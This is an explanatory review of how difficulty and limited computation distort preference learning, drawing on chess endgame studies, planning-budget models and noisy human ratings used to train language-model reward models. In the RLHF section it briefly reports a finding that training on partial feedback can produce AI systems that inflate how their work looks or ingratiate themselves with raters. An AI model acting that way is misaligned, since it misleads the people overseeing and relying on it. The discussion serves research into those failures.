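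Most chess positions are too complicated for endgame tables. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) used a chess program's estimates to identify large mistakes in ordinary games, and trained a neural network that predicted them significantly better than simpler methods. However, *Otter* (2026) reports that its model of human play still predicts too few blunders, and that all earlier models share this limitation. A preference learner that relied on such a model would tend to treat some blunders as deliberate choices.

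### Quick wins and long wins

In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) measured how hard individual moves are to evaluate and analyzed about 227 million choices by 237,000 experienced players on the chess site Lichess. Every position had at least one winning move and at least one non-winning move. Players chose a non-winning move about 6% of the time, roughly a quarter of the rate for random moves.

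The main measure of a move's complexity is its depth to mate, because a longer win usually means more continuations to consider. A second measure is width, the number of replies available to the opponent right after the move.

Players made mistakes more often when the quickest available win took more moves. This was still true when Salant and Spenkuch compared positions with the same numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves. Such positions have the same share of blunders among the available moves (b/n) and the same mix of draws and losses among those blunders, so neither can explain the extra mistakes.

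Giving each position its own β could fit these mistakes, but not the choices between winning moves in the same position. In the earlier example, the softmax rule gives the win in 19 and the win in 47 the same probability for every β, because their values are equal. But in the 2022 paper, Salant and Spenkuch estimate that players were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose the simplest winning move in a position than the most complex one. Difficulty therefore seems to belong to individual options as well as to the whole problem.

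Comparisons between positions gave the same result. When the other moves were similar, each extra move of depth lowered the probability that players chose a particular winning move by about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 17%. Depth had a much smaller and opposite effect on losing moves. Players were more likely to choose a losing move if the loss was further off and so presumably harder to see.

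Skill seems to be partly the ability to evaluate harder moves. Titled players, such as grandmasters, made about as many mistakes as untitled players when the quickest win took fewer than 30 moves. When the win took longer, they made clearly fewer. Having more time also helped them more than it helped untitled players.

Salant and Spenkuch checked their measures in an experiment with 3,966 online chess players. Each participant saw up to 25 endgame positions, each with one legal move highlighted, and had 5 to 45 seconds to say whether that move won, drew or lost. Every correct answer earned one ticket in a raffle for gift certificates, so the reward did not depend on the depth of the move.

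Participants misjudged 31% of the winning and losing moves. Among moves in the same position, 10 extra moves of depth raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points. Width had a smaller effect across all participants. Among Lichess users alone, its effect was too small to detect reliably once the researchers controlled for depth and position.

### Taking the first move that looks good enough

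Salant and Spenkuch explain these choices with the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best. In their model, a player considers the legal moves one at a time in random order and forms an impression of each, with noisier impressions for more complex moves. The player takes the first move whose impression exceeds a threshold, or the last move if none does.

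The threshold lies between the average impression of a winning move and the average impression of a losing one. Extra noise therefore makes a winning move more likely to fall below the threshold and a losing move more likely to rise above it. This matches the pattern in the data.

The usual alternative is maximizing, in which a player forms an impression of several moves and picks the one with the highest. The two models disagree about complex winning moves. Suppose a position has only three legal moves, all of them winning and worth 1, and the threshold is 0.5. Let the impressions be normally distributed around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for the two quick wins and 1 for the long one. These numbers are invented, but they show how the models differ:

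| | All three wins quick | One long win, satisficing | One long win, maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long win | – | 24% | 45% |
| Each quick win | 33% | 38% | 28% |

A satisficing player who considers the long win first rejects it 31% of the time, and so chooses the quick wins more often. A maximizing player chooses the long win more often than either quick win, because their impression of the long win is noisier and therefore more likely to be the highest of the three.

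Salant and Spenkuch found that when one winning move became more complex, players chose the other winning moves more often, as satisficing predicts. The result also rules out the explanation that players consider only some of the moves and pick the best of those, provided that which moves they consider depends only on the moves' values.

The result was the same in slow games, in positions with ten or fewer legal moves, and when the researchers left out the simplest winning move in each position. This suggests that it did not arise only because players were rushed and took the first good move they saw, though most of the games were fast and the median player spent about a second on each move. A smaller dataset from international tournaments gave broadly similar results.

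The researchers also tested the hypothesis of maximizing separately for each of the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 decisions in the data. They rejected it for more than 80% of these players at the 5% significance level.

The random-error derivation of the softmax rule assumes that people choose the option with the highest value after random error is added. If a modeler kept this assumption and added difficulty by giving harder options larger errors, the model would predict that people prefer the hardest of several equally good options, but chess players prefer easier ones.

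The test assumes that complexity makes impressions noisier but not lower on average, so it does not rule out every kind of maximizing. A cautious player might discount an unclear impression. Suppose the player starts out expecting moves to be worth 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and combines this expectation with each impression by Bayes' rule. With the noise levels above, the player's final estimate would average 0.94 for a quick win and 0.5 for the long one. A player who always picked the move with the highest estimate would then usually choose a quick win.

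A preference learner could infer the wrong values in either case. In the satisficing example, a program using the softmax rule with β = 1 would infer that the player values each quick win 0.48 more than the long one, although all three wins are worth the same.

### Whether a long win is worth as much

All of this assumes that a win in 47 moves is worth as much as a win in 19. That is true under perfect play, but real players may make a mistake before the end. After choosing a winning move, the players in Salant and Spenkuch's data went on to win 74% of the games, draw 20% and lose 5%.

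Even grandmasters can fail to finish a long win. Haworth, in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, recalls two games in which Walter Browne had a queen against the rook of Belle, a program that defended perfectly. In both, perfect play would have led to checkmate or a winning capture within 31 moves. Browne did not manage it within 50 moves in the first game, so Belle could claim a draw. After more preparation, he won the second on exactly the fiftieth move.

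Suppose a player has a 2% chance of letting the win slip into a draw on each later move. After choosing the win in 19, the player has nine more moves to make and an 83% chance of winning, compared with 23 more moves and a 63% chance after choosing the win in 47. If a draw is worth half a win, the two choices are worth 0.92 and 0.81 of a win.

If β makes the player 15 times as likely to choose the quick win as a drawing move, the softmax rule predicts that the player will choose the quick win about twice as often as the long one. If only the long win is available, the player is about 8 times as likely to choose it as a drawing move, so mistakes also become more common. A fixed-noise model could therefore produce both of Salant and Spenkuch's main patterns if it accounted for the player's future mistakes.

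Haworth's model of an imperfect player shows the same thing in a simpler form. A winning player chooses each move with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its depth, raised to a power that represents the player's competence. This is a softmax rule in which the value of a move is minus the logarithm of its depth and β is the competence. With a competence of 1, the player would choose among winning moves with depths of 19, 21 and 47 with probabilities of 43%, 39% and 18%.

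Salant and Spenkuch consider a similar objection, that players may simply enjoy winning quickly. They reply, in part, that the results also hold when every winning move is more than 50 moves deep, where players probably can't tell which win is shorter. But a player can see one winning plan as riskier than another without counting moves.

Their second response uses width. Among winning moves of the same depth, those that leave the opponent more replies tend to lead to slightly shorter games, because the opponent has more chances to choose one that loses faster. Someone who wanted a quick win, or who worried about making a mistake in a long game, should therefore prefer these moves, but players chose them less often.

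This is good evidence that the preference for simple moves is not just a preference for short games. It is less conclusive about the risk of later mistakes, because a shorter game is not necessarily a safer one. When the opponent has more replies, the player also has more threats to prepare for. A more direct test would use the recorded results to compare how often players won after choosing moves of each depth and width.

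The experiment avoids the objection because participants only had to say what the result would be under perfect play, not which move they would choose. Their errors show that deeper moves are harder to evaluate, but not how much of the pattern in real games comes from misjudging long wins and how much from sensibly avoiding them.

Players may avoid long wins because they misjudge them or because they expect to make mistakes. In either case, a preference-learning program that calculates the value of each move by assuming perfect play afterwards, as Ramachandran and Amir's method does, would infer that players care about winning quickly, even if they care only about winning. To correct for misjudgment, the program needs a model of how difficulty affects players' judgment. To correct for expected mistakes, it needs to recalculate the values, using records of how similar games ended or a model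 of how far ahead the player searches.

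## Inferring goals with models of limited computation

The softmax rule starts from the true value of each option and adds noise. A program can instead simulate a person who searches for the best option and stops before finishing. Such a person makes more mistakes on hard problems without any extra noise, because the same amount of search covers less of the problem. A preference learner that uses this kind of model has to infer how much people searched as well as what they wanted.

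### A goal that is hard to find

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the idea with a person walking through a maze. The person goes to a blue star when it is the only star, but to an orange star when both are present. In another maze with both stars, the best route to the orange star is not any longer than in the first, but it takes more search to find, and the person goes to the blue star instead.

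The softmax rule predicts the same choices in both two-star mazes, because the stars and the lengths of the best routes are the same. A program that allows for limited search can infer that the person still wants the orange star but did not find the route to it. It could then suggest the first turn, whereas a program that inferred a preference for the blue star would send the person to the wrong star.

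Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding the route to the orange star takes 5 search steps in the easy maze and 15 in the hard one. The blue star is always easy to find. The person searches for either 10 or 20 steps and then, 90% of the time, walks to their favorite among the stars they have found. The program starts with equal probabilities for the four combinations of favorite star and search length. Its data are one trip to the orange star in the easy maze and one to the blue star in the hard maze.

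| Favorite star | Steps of search | Chance of choosing orange in the easy maze | Chance of choosing blue in the hard maze | Probability after both trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 10 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Orange | 20 | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Blue | 10 | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| Blue | 20 | 10% | 90% | 8% |

The program's final probability that the person prefers the orange star is 83%. A fixed-noise program with the same 90% reliability would stay at 50%, because it treats the two trips as equal evidence in opposite directions.

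The trip in the hard maze is weak evidence even on its own. Given only that trip, the program would still assign the orange star a 36% chance of being the favorite, compared with 10% for the fixed-noise program.

### Adding up over all the budgets

An inference budget is the amount of search or reasoning a person is assumed to do before choosing. Jacob and colleagues let it change from one action to the next, and give each person or group of people a probability distribution over budgets. The probability of an action is then

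P(action) = Σ P(budget | person) × P(action | values, budget),

where the sum runs over all possible budgets. The program looks for the values and the budget distributions that best explain all the observed actions together. People can share the same values and differ only in their budgets, as chess players do if they all want to win.

The program can often compute this sum with one search instead of a separate search for every budget, because many search algorithms can stop at any point and give their best answer so far. These are called anytime algorithms. A search that runs for 20 steps produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps along the way, so the program only has to record them. One run of 20 steps replaces 20 separate runs with a total of 210 steps.

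The program can reuse a search for different budgets, but it generally has to search again when it changes its guess about the person's values. Jacob and colleagues avoided this in their chess experiment by first learning how good each position was and then fitting only the budgets.

### From simulated mazes to human games

The first test of the model used simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead and used a formula to judge the positions they could reach. In that formula, the influence of a more valuable exit fades faster with distance, so an agent has to search close to the exit to notice how good it is. The program was given the formula and the kind of search, and had to infer how far ahead the agents looked and the value of each exit.

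It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model with a fitted β. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted β did not differ significantly between agents that looked 1 move ahead and agents that looked 20 moves ahead.

The comparison probably overstates the new model's advantage. The softmax model scored each move by the best exit the agent could still reach afterward, apparently with no penalty for distance. If agents can turn back, every direction gets the same score, which may be why the softmax model did no better than guessing among four directions.

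Jacob and colleagues suggest that the program's remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of what the exits were worth. If so, it had learned how far ahead the agents looked but not exactly how much they valued each exit, which matters more for learning preferences. But the agents also chose their moves partly at random, so even a program with the correct values would have made some wrong predictions. The paper does not report how close the inferred values were to the true ones.

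The advantage nearly disappeared with people. One test used records of a game in which a speaker sees three colors and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. Speakers adapt their descriptions to the other colors, so they may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more clearly purple. The budget here is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. With a budget of zero, players use and understand words literally.

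The third test was to predict moves in online chess games. The comparison model also searched, rather than using a softmax rule, and had a fitted parameter for how much the search relied on a player's likely first instinct.

| Test | How the researchers grouped players or rounds | Comparison model | Inference budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move in simulated mazes | By agent | 20% | 44% |
| Color the speaker meant | By skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
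| Color the speaker meant | By difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Color the listener picked | By skill | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Color the listener picked | By difficulty | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Next move in chess | By player's rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |

Guessing which color a speaker meant is the paper's best test of goal inference, because the speakers were real people and the researchers knew the right answer. The budget model did slightly better than the softmax model in one version and slightly worse in the other. A model in which everyone takes words literally scored 83.3%, so a theory of reasoning could add little.

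The chess result amounts to about 48 more correct predictions in 12,040 moves. Most of the benefit came from including any search. A network that imitated players without searching scored 42.06%, and a search with the same budget for everyone scored 43.64%. Since the program assumed that all players wanted to win, this test could not show whether budgets help infer goals.

The inferred budgets seem to reflect real differences in how much people compute. In chess they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. In the color game, they suggested that speakers reasoned about the listener only when the colors were hardest to tell apart, and that the least successful pairs of players took words literally.

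The results for mazes and people probably differ partly because the simulated agents used exactly the search that the program assumed. People may use a different method, and if so, stopping the assumed search early would not reproduce their mistakes.

### Letting β vary with the situation

A modeler who does not know how people search can keep the softmax rule and let β depend on the situation. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function β(s), where s is a state, such as a position in a maze. The probability of a path is then

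P(path) is proportional to exp(Σ β(s) × reward(s)),

where the sum runs over the states on the path. Both β(s) and the reward are weighted sums of a few features of the state.

As before, one person's choices reveal only the product of β and the reward, but Lerner shows how several people's choices could separate them. Suppose each state has two features, x and y, and a person's behavior shows that the product is

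(x + 2y) × (3x + y).

Either factor could be the reward. Now suppose a second person has the same goal but different strengths, and their behavior gives

(x + 2y) × (x + 5y).

The factor they share, x + 2y, must be the reward, though its scale remains unknown, as always. The method therefore needs several people who want the same thing, such as players told to earn as many points as possible.

The method also requires that people differ in which situations they find hard. If two people have the same β(s), their products are identical and the second person adds no information. The method also depends on describing states by a few features. If every state had its own reward and its own β, a program could double the reward in one state, halve everyone's β there, and fit the data just as well.

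Another weakness of the formula is that β(s) multiplies the reward a person collects in a state, whereas difficulty affects the choices they make there. Suppose someone is deciding whether to enter a confusing building, and a sign lists the rewards inside. This decision is easy, but the formula implies that they will respond weakly to those rewards because the building is confusing.

There is almost no evidence on how well this works. Lerner recovered the correct parameters in one small simulated grid, and designed but did not run several experiments with human data.

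### People with different skills

Earlier work had already used differences between people to separate good behavior from bad. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe each state by the skills it requires and each person by the skills they have. Someone may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming, for instance. The match between the two gives an expertise level between 0 and 1, and

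P(action) = expertise × P(action by an expert) + (1 − expertise) / number of actions.

A person with no expertise acts at random. The program estimates everyone's skills and the expert's behavior together, without prior information about who is good at what. It learns how an expert would act but doesn't infer what the expert wants.

Even this is ambiguous. If everyone goes left 80% of the time at a fork, they may all be experts, and that may be how often experts go left. Or experts may always go left, and everyone may have an expertise of 0.6, which means they choose as an expert would 60% of the time and at random otherwise (0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8). Beliaev and colleagues prove that a program can rule out the wrong explanation if, roughly, it is given the skills each state requires and those requirements overlap enough that people's performance elsewhere determines their expertise at the fork.

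Letting expertise vary between states helped in only one experiment, a simulation designed to require it. Three simulated demonstrators each performed three tasks in a row, and each demonstrator was an expert at a different one. When they acted competently only 10% of the time on their other two tasks, the best demonstrator scored 0.58 and the program that learned from all three scored 0.80. When all three were competent at everything, the program scored 0.89, slightly below the demonstrators' 0.94.

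Letting a person's expertise vary by situation did not improve results in the other three experiments, two of which used human data. With one expertise level per person, the program still learned to control a robot arm better than methods that ignored who gave each demonstration. It also ranked five groups of chess players in the correct order without seeing their ratings. People may have been about equally skilled across the situations in these tasks, or the program may not have had enough data to learn the differences.

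In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) extended the idea to rewards. They gave each person a single β for all states and a personal bias, so each person acts on the true reward plus their own error. In simulated grids, behavior learned this way earned 30.3% more reward on average than behavior learned with the standard method. In one example, the simulated people visited a corner too often. The standard method mistakenly assigned the corner a high reward, and the new method largely avoided this error.

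The result depends on how the researchers generated the biases. They drew each person's bias at random around zero, so the errors tended to cancel across people. But difficulty often pushes everyone's errors in the same direction, as the high monthly fee did, and the program would include such a shared error in its estimate of the true reward.

The method is also not guaranteed to find the true reward. A shared reward of zero and a different "bias" for each person could fit the data just as well, so the version for more complex tasks penalizes large biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the learned rewards only in the grids.

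In a test on two Atari games, adding human recordings to simulated expert play raised the program's scores. But the recordings differed from the simulator in color and timing, so the program may have done well by giving less weight to an unsuitable source, not by modeling human mistakes.

### Foresight that varies from moment to moment

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) return to limited planning but let its depth change with the situation. They fitted a separate model to each of 52 people crossing simulated roads on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

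Their starting point was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In that method, one network learns a reward that distinguishes a person's actions from a simulated agent's, while the agent learns to earn that reward. The standard version has one agent that plans without a limit on how far ahead it counts rewards. Kim and colleagues made two changes:

1. They trained four agents on the same reward, each with a different planning depth. An agent with depth 5 adds up the rewards of the next five steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps on the road crossing, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps on the highway, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.
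2. They then froze the reward and the agents and trained a router, a small network that decides how much weight each agent gets in each state.

The predicted probability of an action is

P(action | state) = Σ P(depth | state) × P(action | state, depth).

For example, in one training run, when a vehicle was next to the pedestrian, the agents with depths 2 and 3 waited about 37% of the time, while those with depths 5 and 10 waited about 23% of the time. The router can therefore predict more waiting by giving the shallower agents more weight.

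The researchers tested the models on road maps and traffic scenarios that they had left out of training. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's.

| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One agent with a limited depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Four depths, with weights fixed during each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Four depths, with weights that depend on the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
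| Direct imitation, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

On the road crossing, limiting the depth accounted for most of the improvement over the standard method. State-dependent weights improved on fixed weights by 3 percentage points. On the highway they added about 4 points, but part of that gain did not require a router. In one training run, weighting all four agents equally in every state reached 0.688, compared with 0.720 for the router. Averaging several imperfect models often improves predictions, whatever the models represent.

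The highway figures are also less impressive than they look. People took no action in 79.4% of the moments tested, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would have scored 0.794, higher than any of the models that learned a reward.

An agent with a depth of 5 can still respond to rewards 20 steps away through its learned estimate, whereas the short-sighted agent in the frozen grid ignored everything beyond its horizon. Kim and colleagues show that if the estimates were perfect, depth would not change, on average, how an agent judged its actions. The four agents therefore differ because their estimates are imperfect, and those imperfections may or may not resemble the limits of human foresight.

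Near a vehicle, inferred depth tended to fall in the road-crossing task and rise in the highway task. Kim and colleagues warn that extra noise in people's choices near vehicles could look like a change in depth. In the highway task, estimates of how much each person's depth changed had correlations of only about 0.2 between training runs.

### Better predictions from a similar reward

The new method predicted people's actions better, but it learned a reward similar to the standard method's. Across states and actions, the two rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 on the road crossing and 0.86 on the highway. On the road crossing, rewards from two runs of the same method with different random starting points were only slightly more correlated, at about 0.80 for the new method and 0.85 for the standard one. On the highway, rewards from two runs of the same method were about as correlated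 as rewards from the two different methods.

A better model of mistakes may not change the inferred preferences. Suppose customers choose less reliably in the evening. A program that accounts for this will predict their choices better. But if the phone company offers every plan equally often in the morning and in the evening, a fixed-noise program will still rank the plans correctly, because customers choose better plans more often at both times. Misattribution can reverse a ranking only when difficulty affects some options more than others, as it did with plan Y.

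The similar rewards could therefore mean that limited foresight did not favor particular actions in these tasks, and that the standard method's estimate was about right. They could also mean that both methods' estimates were wrong in the same way. Nobody knows each participant's true reward, and Kim and colleagues do not claim to have recovered it.

Their training procedure also made a large change unlikely. The researchers froze the reward before training the router, so the router could not affect it. While learning the reward, they gave all four depths equal weight in every state. In earlier runs, they let the router take part in learning the reward, but accuracy on the training data fell from 0.768 to 0.726. Both methods also gave their agents the same preset bonuses or penalties for how an episode ended, such as a penalty for a collision, so the agents had part of the goal from the start.

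A high overall correlation can also hide differences in the cases that matter most. On the road crossing, the two rewards differed most when a car was very close and the person had not yet stepped onto the road. Converted into choice probabilities, the standard reward made stepping forward 20 percentage points more likely than waiting, while the new one made it only 5 points more likely. A learner advising pedestrians could give different advice in those moments depending on which reward it used.

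### What each model requires

| Model | Main assumption | Extra data or computation | Evidence that it finds true goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference budgets (Jacob and colleagues) | People stop a known kind of search early | Repeated searches while learning values | Recovered budgets in simulation; guessed speakers' colors about as well as softmax |
| State-dependent β (Lerner) | A few features determine both β and the reward | Several people with one goal and different strengths | One small simulation |
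| State-dependent expertise (Beliaev and colleagues) | People without the right skills act at random | Several people, with a record of who did what | None, because it learns behavior and not goals |
| Personal β and bias (Beliaev and Pedarsani) | People's biases differ and tend to cancel | Several people, with a separate bias for each | Better rewards in simulated grids |
| State-dependent foresight (Kim and colleagues) | Planning depth varies but the reward does not | 4.0 to 4.4 times the processor time of the standard method | Rewards similar to the standard method's; true rewards unknown |

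Inference budgets address misattribution most directly, because the program can compute which goals are hard to find before it is given any choices. A freely varying β provides no such independent information about difficulty. Using inference budgets requires the modeler to know roughly how people search. Models based on skill don't require this knowledge, but they rely on differences between people and cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes.

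None of the human experiments shows that these models recover a known goal better than the softmax rule does. Lerner proposed testing this with recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which the researcher knows how players score points. One program would infer a reward from the recordings, and a second would play the game to maximize that reward. The more points the second program earned, the closer the inferred reward would be to the real one. For a fair comparison, the softmax model should have a separate β for each player, since the new model also uses the players' identities. The test would be most informative in kitchens where the most valuable actions are also the hardest to work out, because elsewhere a fixed β may rank the actions correctly.

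## Human comparisons used to train language models

Difficulty also affects the choices that developers use to train language models. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a program that can score any answer. According to Liu and colleagues, developers often start with a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Training fits these scores to the raters' choices using the Bradley-Terry model, usually with β = 1. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

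Raters can easily see whether an answer is polite or neatly laid out, but they have to search to find out whether a statistic is real, and they may have to run code or follow every line of a proof to know whether it works. Length makes all of this harder. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), where raters had to read long texts, only 24% of crowdworkers passed a simple attention check, even though the researchers had screened them and offered a bonus for passing.

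### An error that few raters notice

Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one gives the wrong dose. The error lowers that answer's value by 3 on the raters' own values, but only one rater in ten checks the dose. With β = 1, those who check choose the correct answer 95% of the time, and the rest choose at random. An untidy layout lowers an answer's value by only 0.5, but every rater sees it.

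| Flaw | True cost | Raters who notice | Choices for the better answer | Cost the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 3 | 10% | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| Untidy layout | 0.5 | 100% | 62.2% | 0.5 |

The reward model therefore gives a tidy answer with the wrong dose a higher score than an untidy answer with the right one. Asking raters to compare these two answers directly doesn't help, because 57% of them would choose the one with the wrong dose. A language model trained on these scores would learn to favor tidy layout over correct facts. The reward model would penalize a wrong dose more than an untidy layout only if more than 27% of raters noticed the wrong dose.

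*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that raters apply the softmax rule to what they believe happened, because they see only part of what the AI did. The paper proves that under certain conditions, training on such feedback is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, goes out of its way to impress raters, or both.

### How often raters are wrong

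Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers already had labels from more careful raters. Individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6%.

If every sentence were equally hard and raters made independent mistakes, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The smaller improvement suggests that the mistakes were concentrated on particular sentences.

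The researchers also ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, which implies about 82% on the rest. Small value gaps are unlikely to explain the lower accuracy, because each sentence counted as either accurate or inaccurate. The careful raters may have made more mistakes on the hard sentences too, which would make everyone else look less accurate there.

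Programmers judge some properties of code more accurately than others. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), 18 developers compared pairs of programs with known answers, three developers to a pair. By majority vote, they identified the correct program 84.9% of the time and the more efficient one 74.9% of the time, but they rated 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure. The developers could test correctness by running the code, but judging security takes specialist knowledge. A reward model trained on these choices would learn little about security, however much the developers cared about it.

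In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026), 51 lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. They chose the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Better documents also tended to be longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker documents to reverse which one in a pair was longer and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing, so without it their accuracy would be only about 56%. Length may be part of quality in legal work, but it is much easier to judge than the reasoning.

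Training on preferences can make the remaining errors harder to find. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. The researchers then used AI raters to test how preference training changes the explanations. Of the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that these raters had accepted without an explanation, they caught 72% when they read explanations the model wrote before preference training and 60% when they read explanations it wrote afterward.

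Asking raters how sure they are may not reveal their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote code. The supervisors ran generic checks and felt confident, but missed defects that caused no visible failure.

### Equal quality, different tastes and difficulty

Raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a common assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. Under this assumption, if 57% of raters choose the wrong dose, then 57% of people prefer it, even though nobody in the example does.

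Repeating a comparison, asking other people, and giving raters more time or evidence can help to separate the causes:

| Cause | Same rater, asked again | Different raters | After careful checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Often switches | Split | Still split |
| Different tastes | Usually repeats the choice | Split | Still split |
| Difficulty that makes raters guess | Often switches | Split | Move toward the better answer |
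| Difficulty that misleads everyone | Usually repeats the choice | Agree on the worse answer | Move toward the better answer |

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. People who choose their usual favorite 80% of the time would be expected to repeat their choices at this rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Consistency was low where raters had first called an answer only "slightly better". The two answers may have been close in value, but raters may also say "slightly" when they can't tell which answer is better.

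*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 81% agreement for people working without AI tools on objective comparisons and 76% on subjective ones. If taste were the main cause of disagreement, the difference would probably be larger. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters have no preference until someone asks, and then make one up. Forcing them to choose hides the fact that they had no preference.

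Careful checking is the most useful test of how difficult a comparison is, but developers rarely pay for it, and most large datasets contain only one judgment of each pair.

### Finding and removing suspicious labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, are noisy, as are 48% of those in another dataset, SHP. These are the shares flagged by Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Nobody checked the flagged labels against the truth, so the figures are not error rates.

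*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that many pairs in HH-RLHF contain two answers of similar quality. If raters choose at random between equally good answers, about half of their choices will conflict with any prediction, although none of them is wrong. The 321,600 samples are also twice the number of comparisons in the training data, so Cleanlab apparently assessed each answer separately. Under that method, a mediocre answer that raters rightly preferred to a bad one can still look as if they should have rejected it.

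Flagging can even pick out correct labels. In the medicine example, a model that learned from the raters would predict that the tidy answer with the wrong dose wins, so the flagged labels would be the 43% that were correct.

Pan and colleagues propose a method that removes suspicious labels during training. It uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between an observed label and one of the reward model's predictions is small if the two answers have similar meanings and the label agrees with the prediction. The method matches only a chosen share of the data, such as 80%, and leaves out the labels with the largest mismatch.

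To test the method, the researchers took three datasets with few flagged labels, treated the original labels as correct and flipped some of them. With 20% of the labels flipped, the reward model's squared error was 24% lower on HelpSteer, 11% lower on UltraFeedback and 36% lower on PKU-SafeRLHF than with ordinary training. The best competing methods had errors 1% to 9% higher than the new method's.

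This method works only if mistaken labels stand out from the labels on similar answers. Flipped labels tend to, but labels from raters who all miss the same kind of error do not. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when noise looks like a systematic pattern.

### A β for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep all the labels but give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as relying too much on the first number they saw. Then

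β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With the settings for the larger of their two datasets (θ = 0.4 and k = 30), β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5.

The researchers took questions with known answers and paired each correct answer with a biased one. They then simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before this training. Training with a fixed β lowered its score to 1.8%, while training with the new method raised it to 67.6%.

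The arithmetic explains the large difference. For a single pair with one correct label and three biased ones, the reward model gives the correct answer a higher score only if the β on the correct label is more than three times the β on each biased label. A β of 0.95 on the correct label and 0.05 on each biased label easily meets this condition. If all four labels have the same β, the biased answer gets the higher score, whatever that β is.

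In this method, β depends on which answer the rater picked, so it isn't a noise model in the usual sense. In effect, the method adds the judge's opinion about who was right. The improvement was more than 80 percentage points for kinds of bias that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, and at most 1 point where its accuracy was below 55%. A useful comparison would be a reward model trained only on the judge's opinions. The method still needs a test with real raters.

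### What down-weighting throws away

Horter and colleagues also tried lowering β on every question likely to cause bias, whichever answer the rater chose. On their smaller dataset, the model scored 9.4%, about the same as the 9.9% with a fixed β. Lowering β only for choices that looked biased gave 54.6%. The test had only 21 questions, but the result makes sense, because reducing the weight of every label on a hard question also reduces the weight of the correct ones.

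Some developers avoid hard comparisons. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) lists asking raters only easy questions among the current proposals for dealing with unreliable feedback. This makes the labels more consistent but discards information about the qualities that are hardest to judge. If a developer in the medicine example dropped every comparison that depended on the dose, the reward model would learn nothing about doses. Its penalty for a wrong dose would fall from 0.18 to zero, further from the true value of 3. Keeping these comparisons at half weight would leave the estimate at 0.18 but make it less certain.

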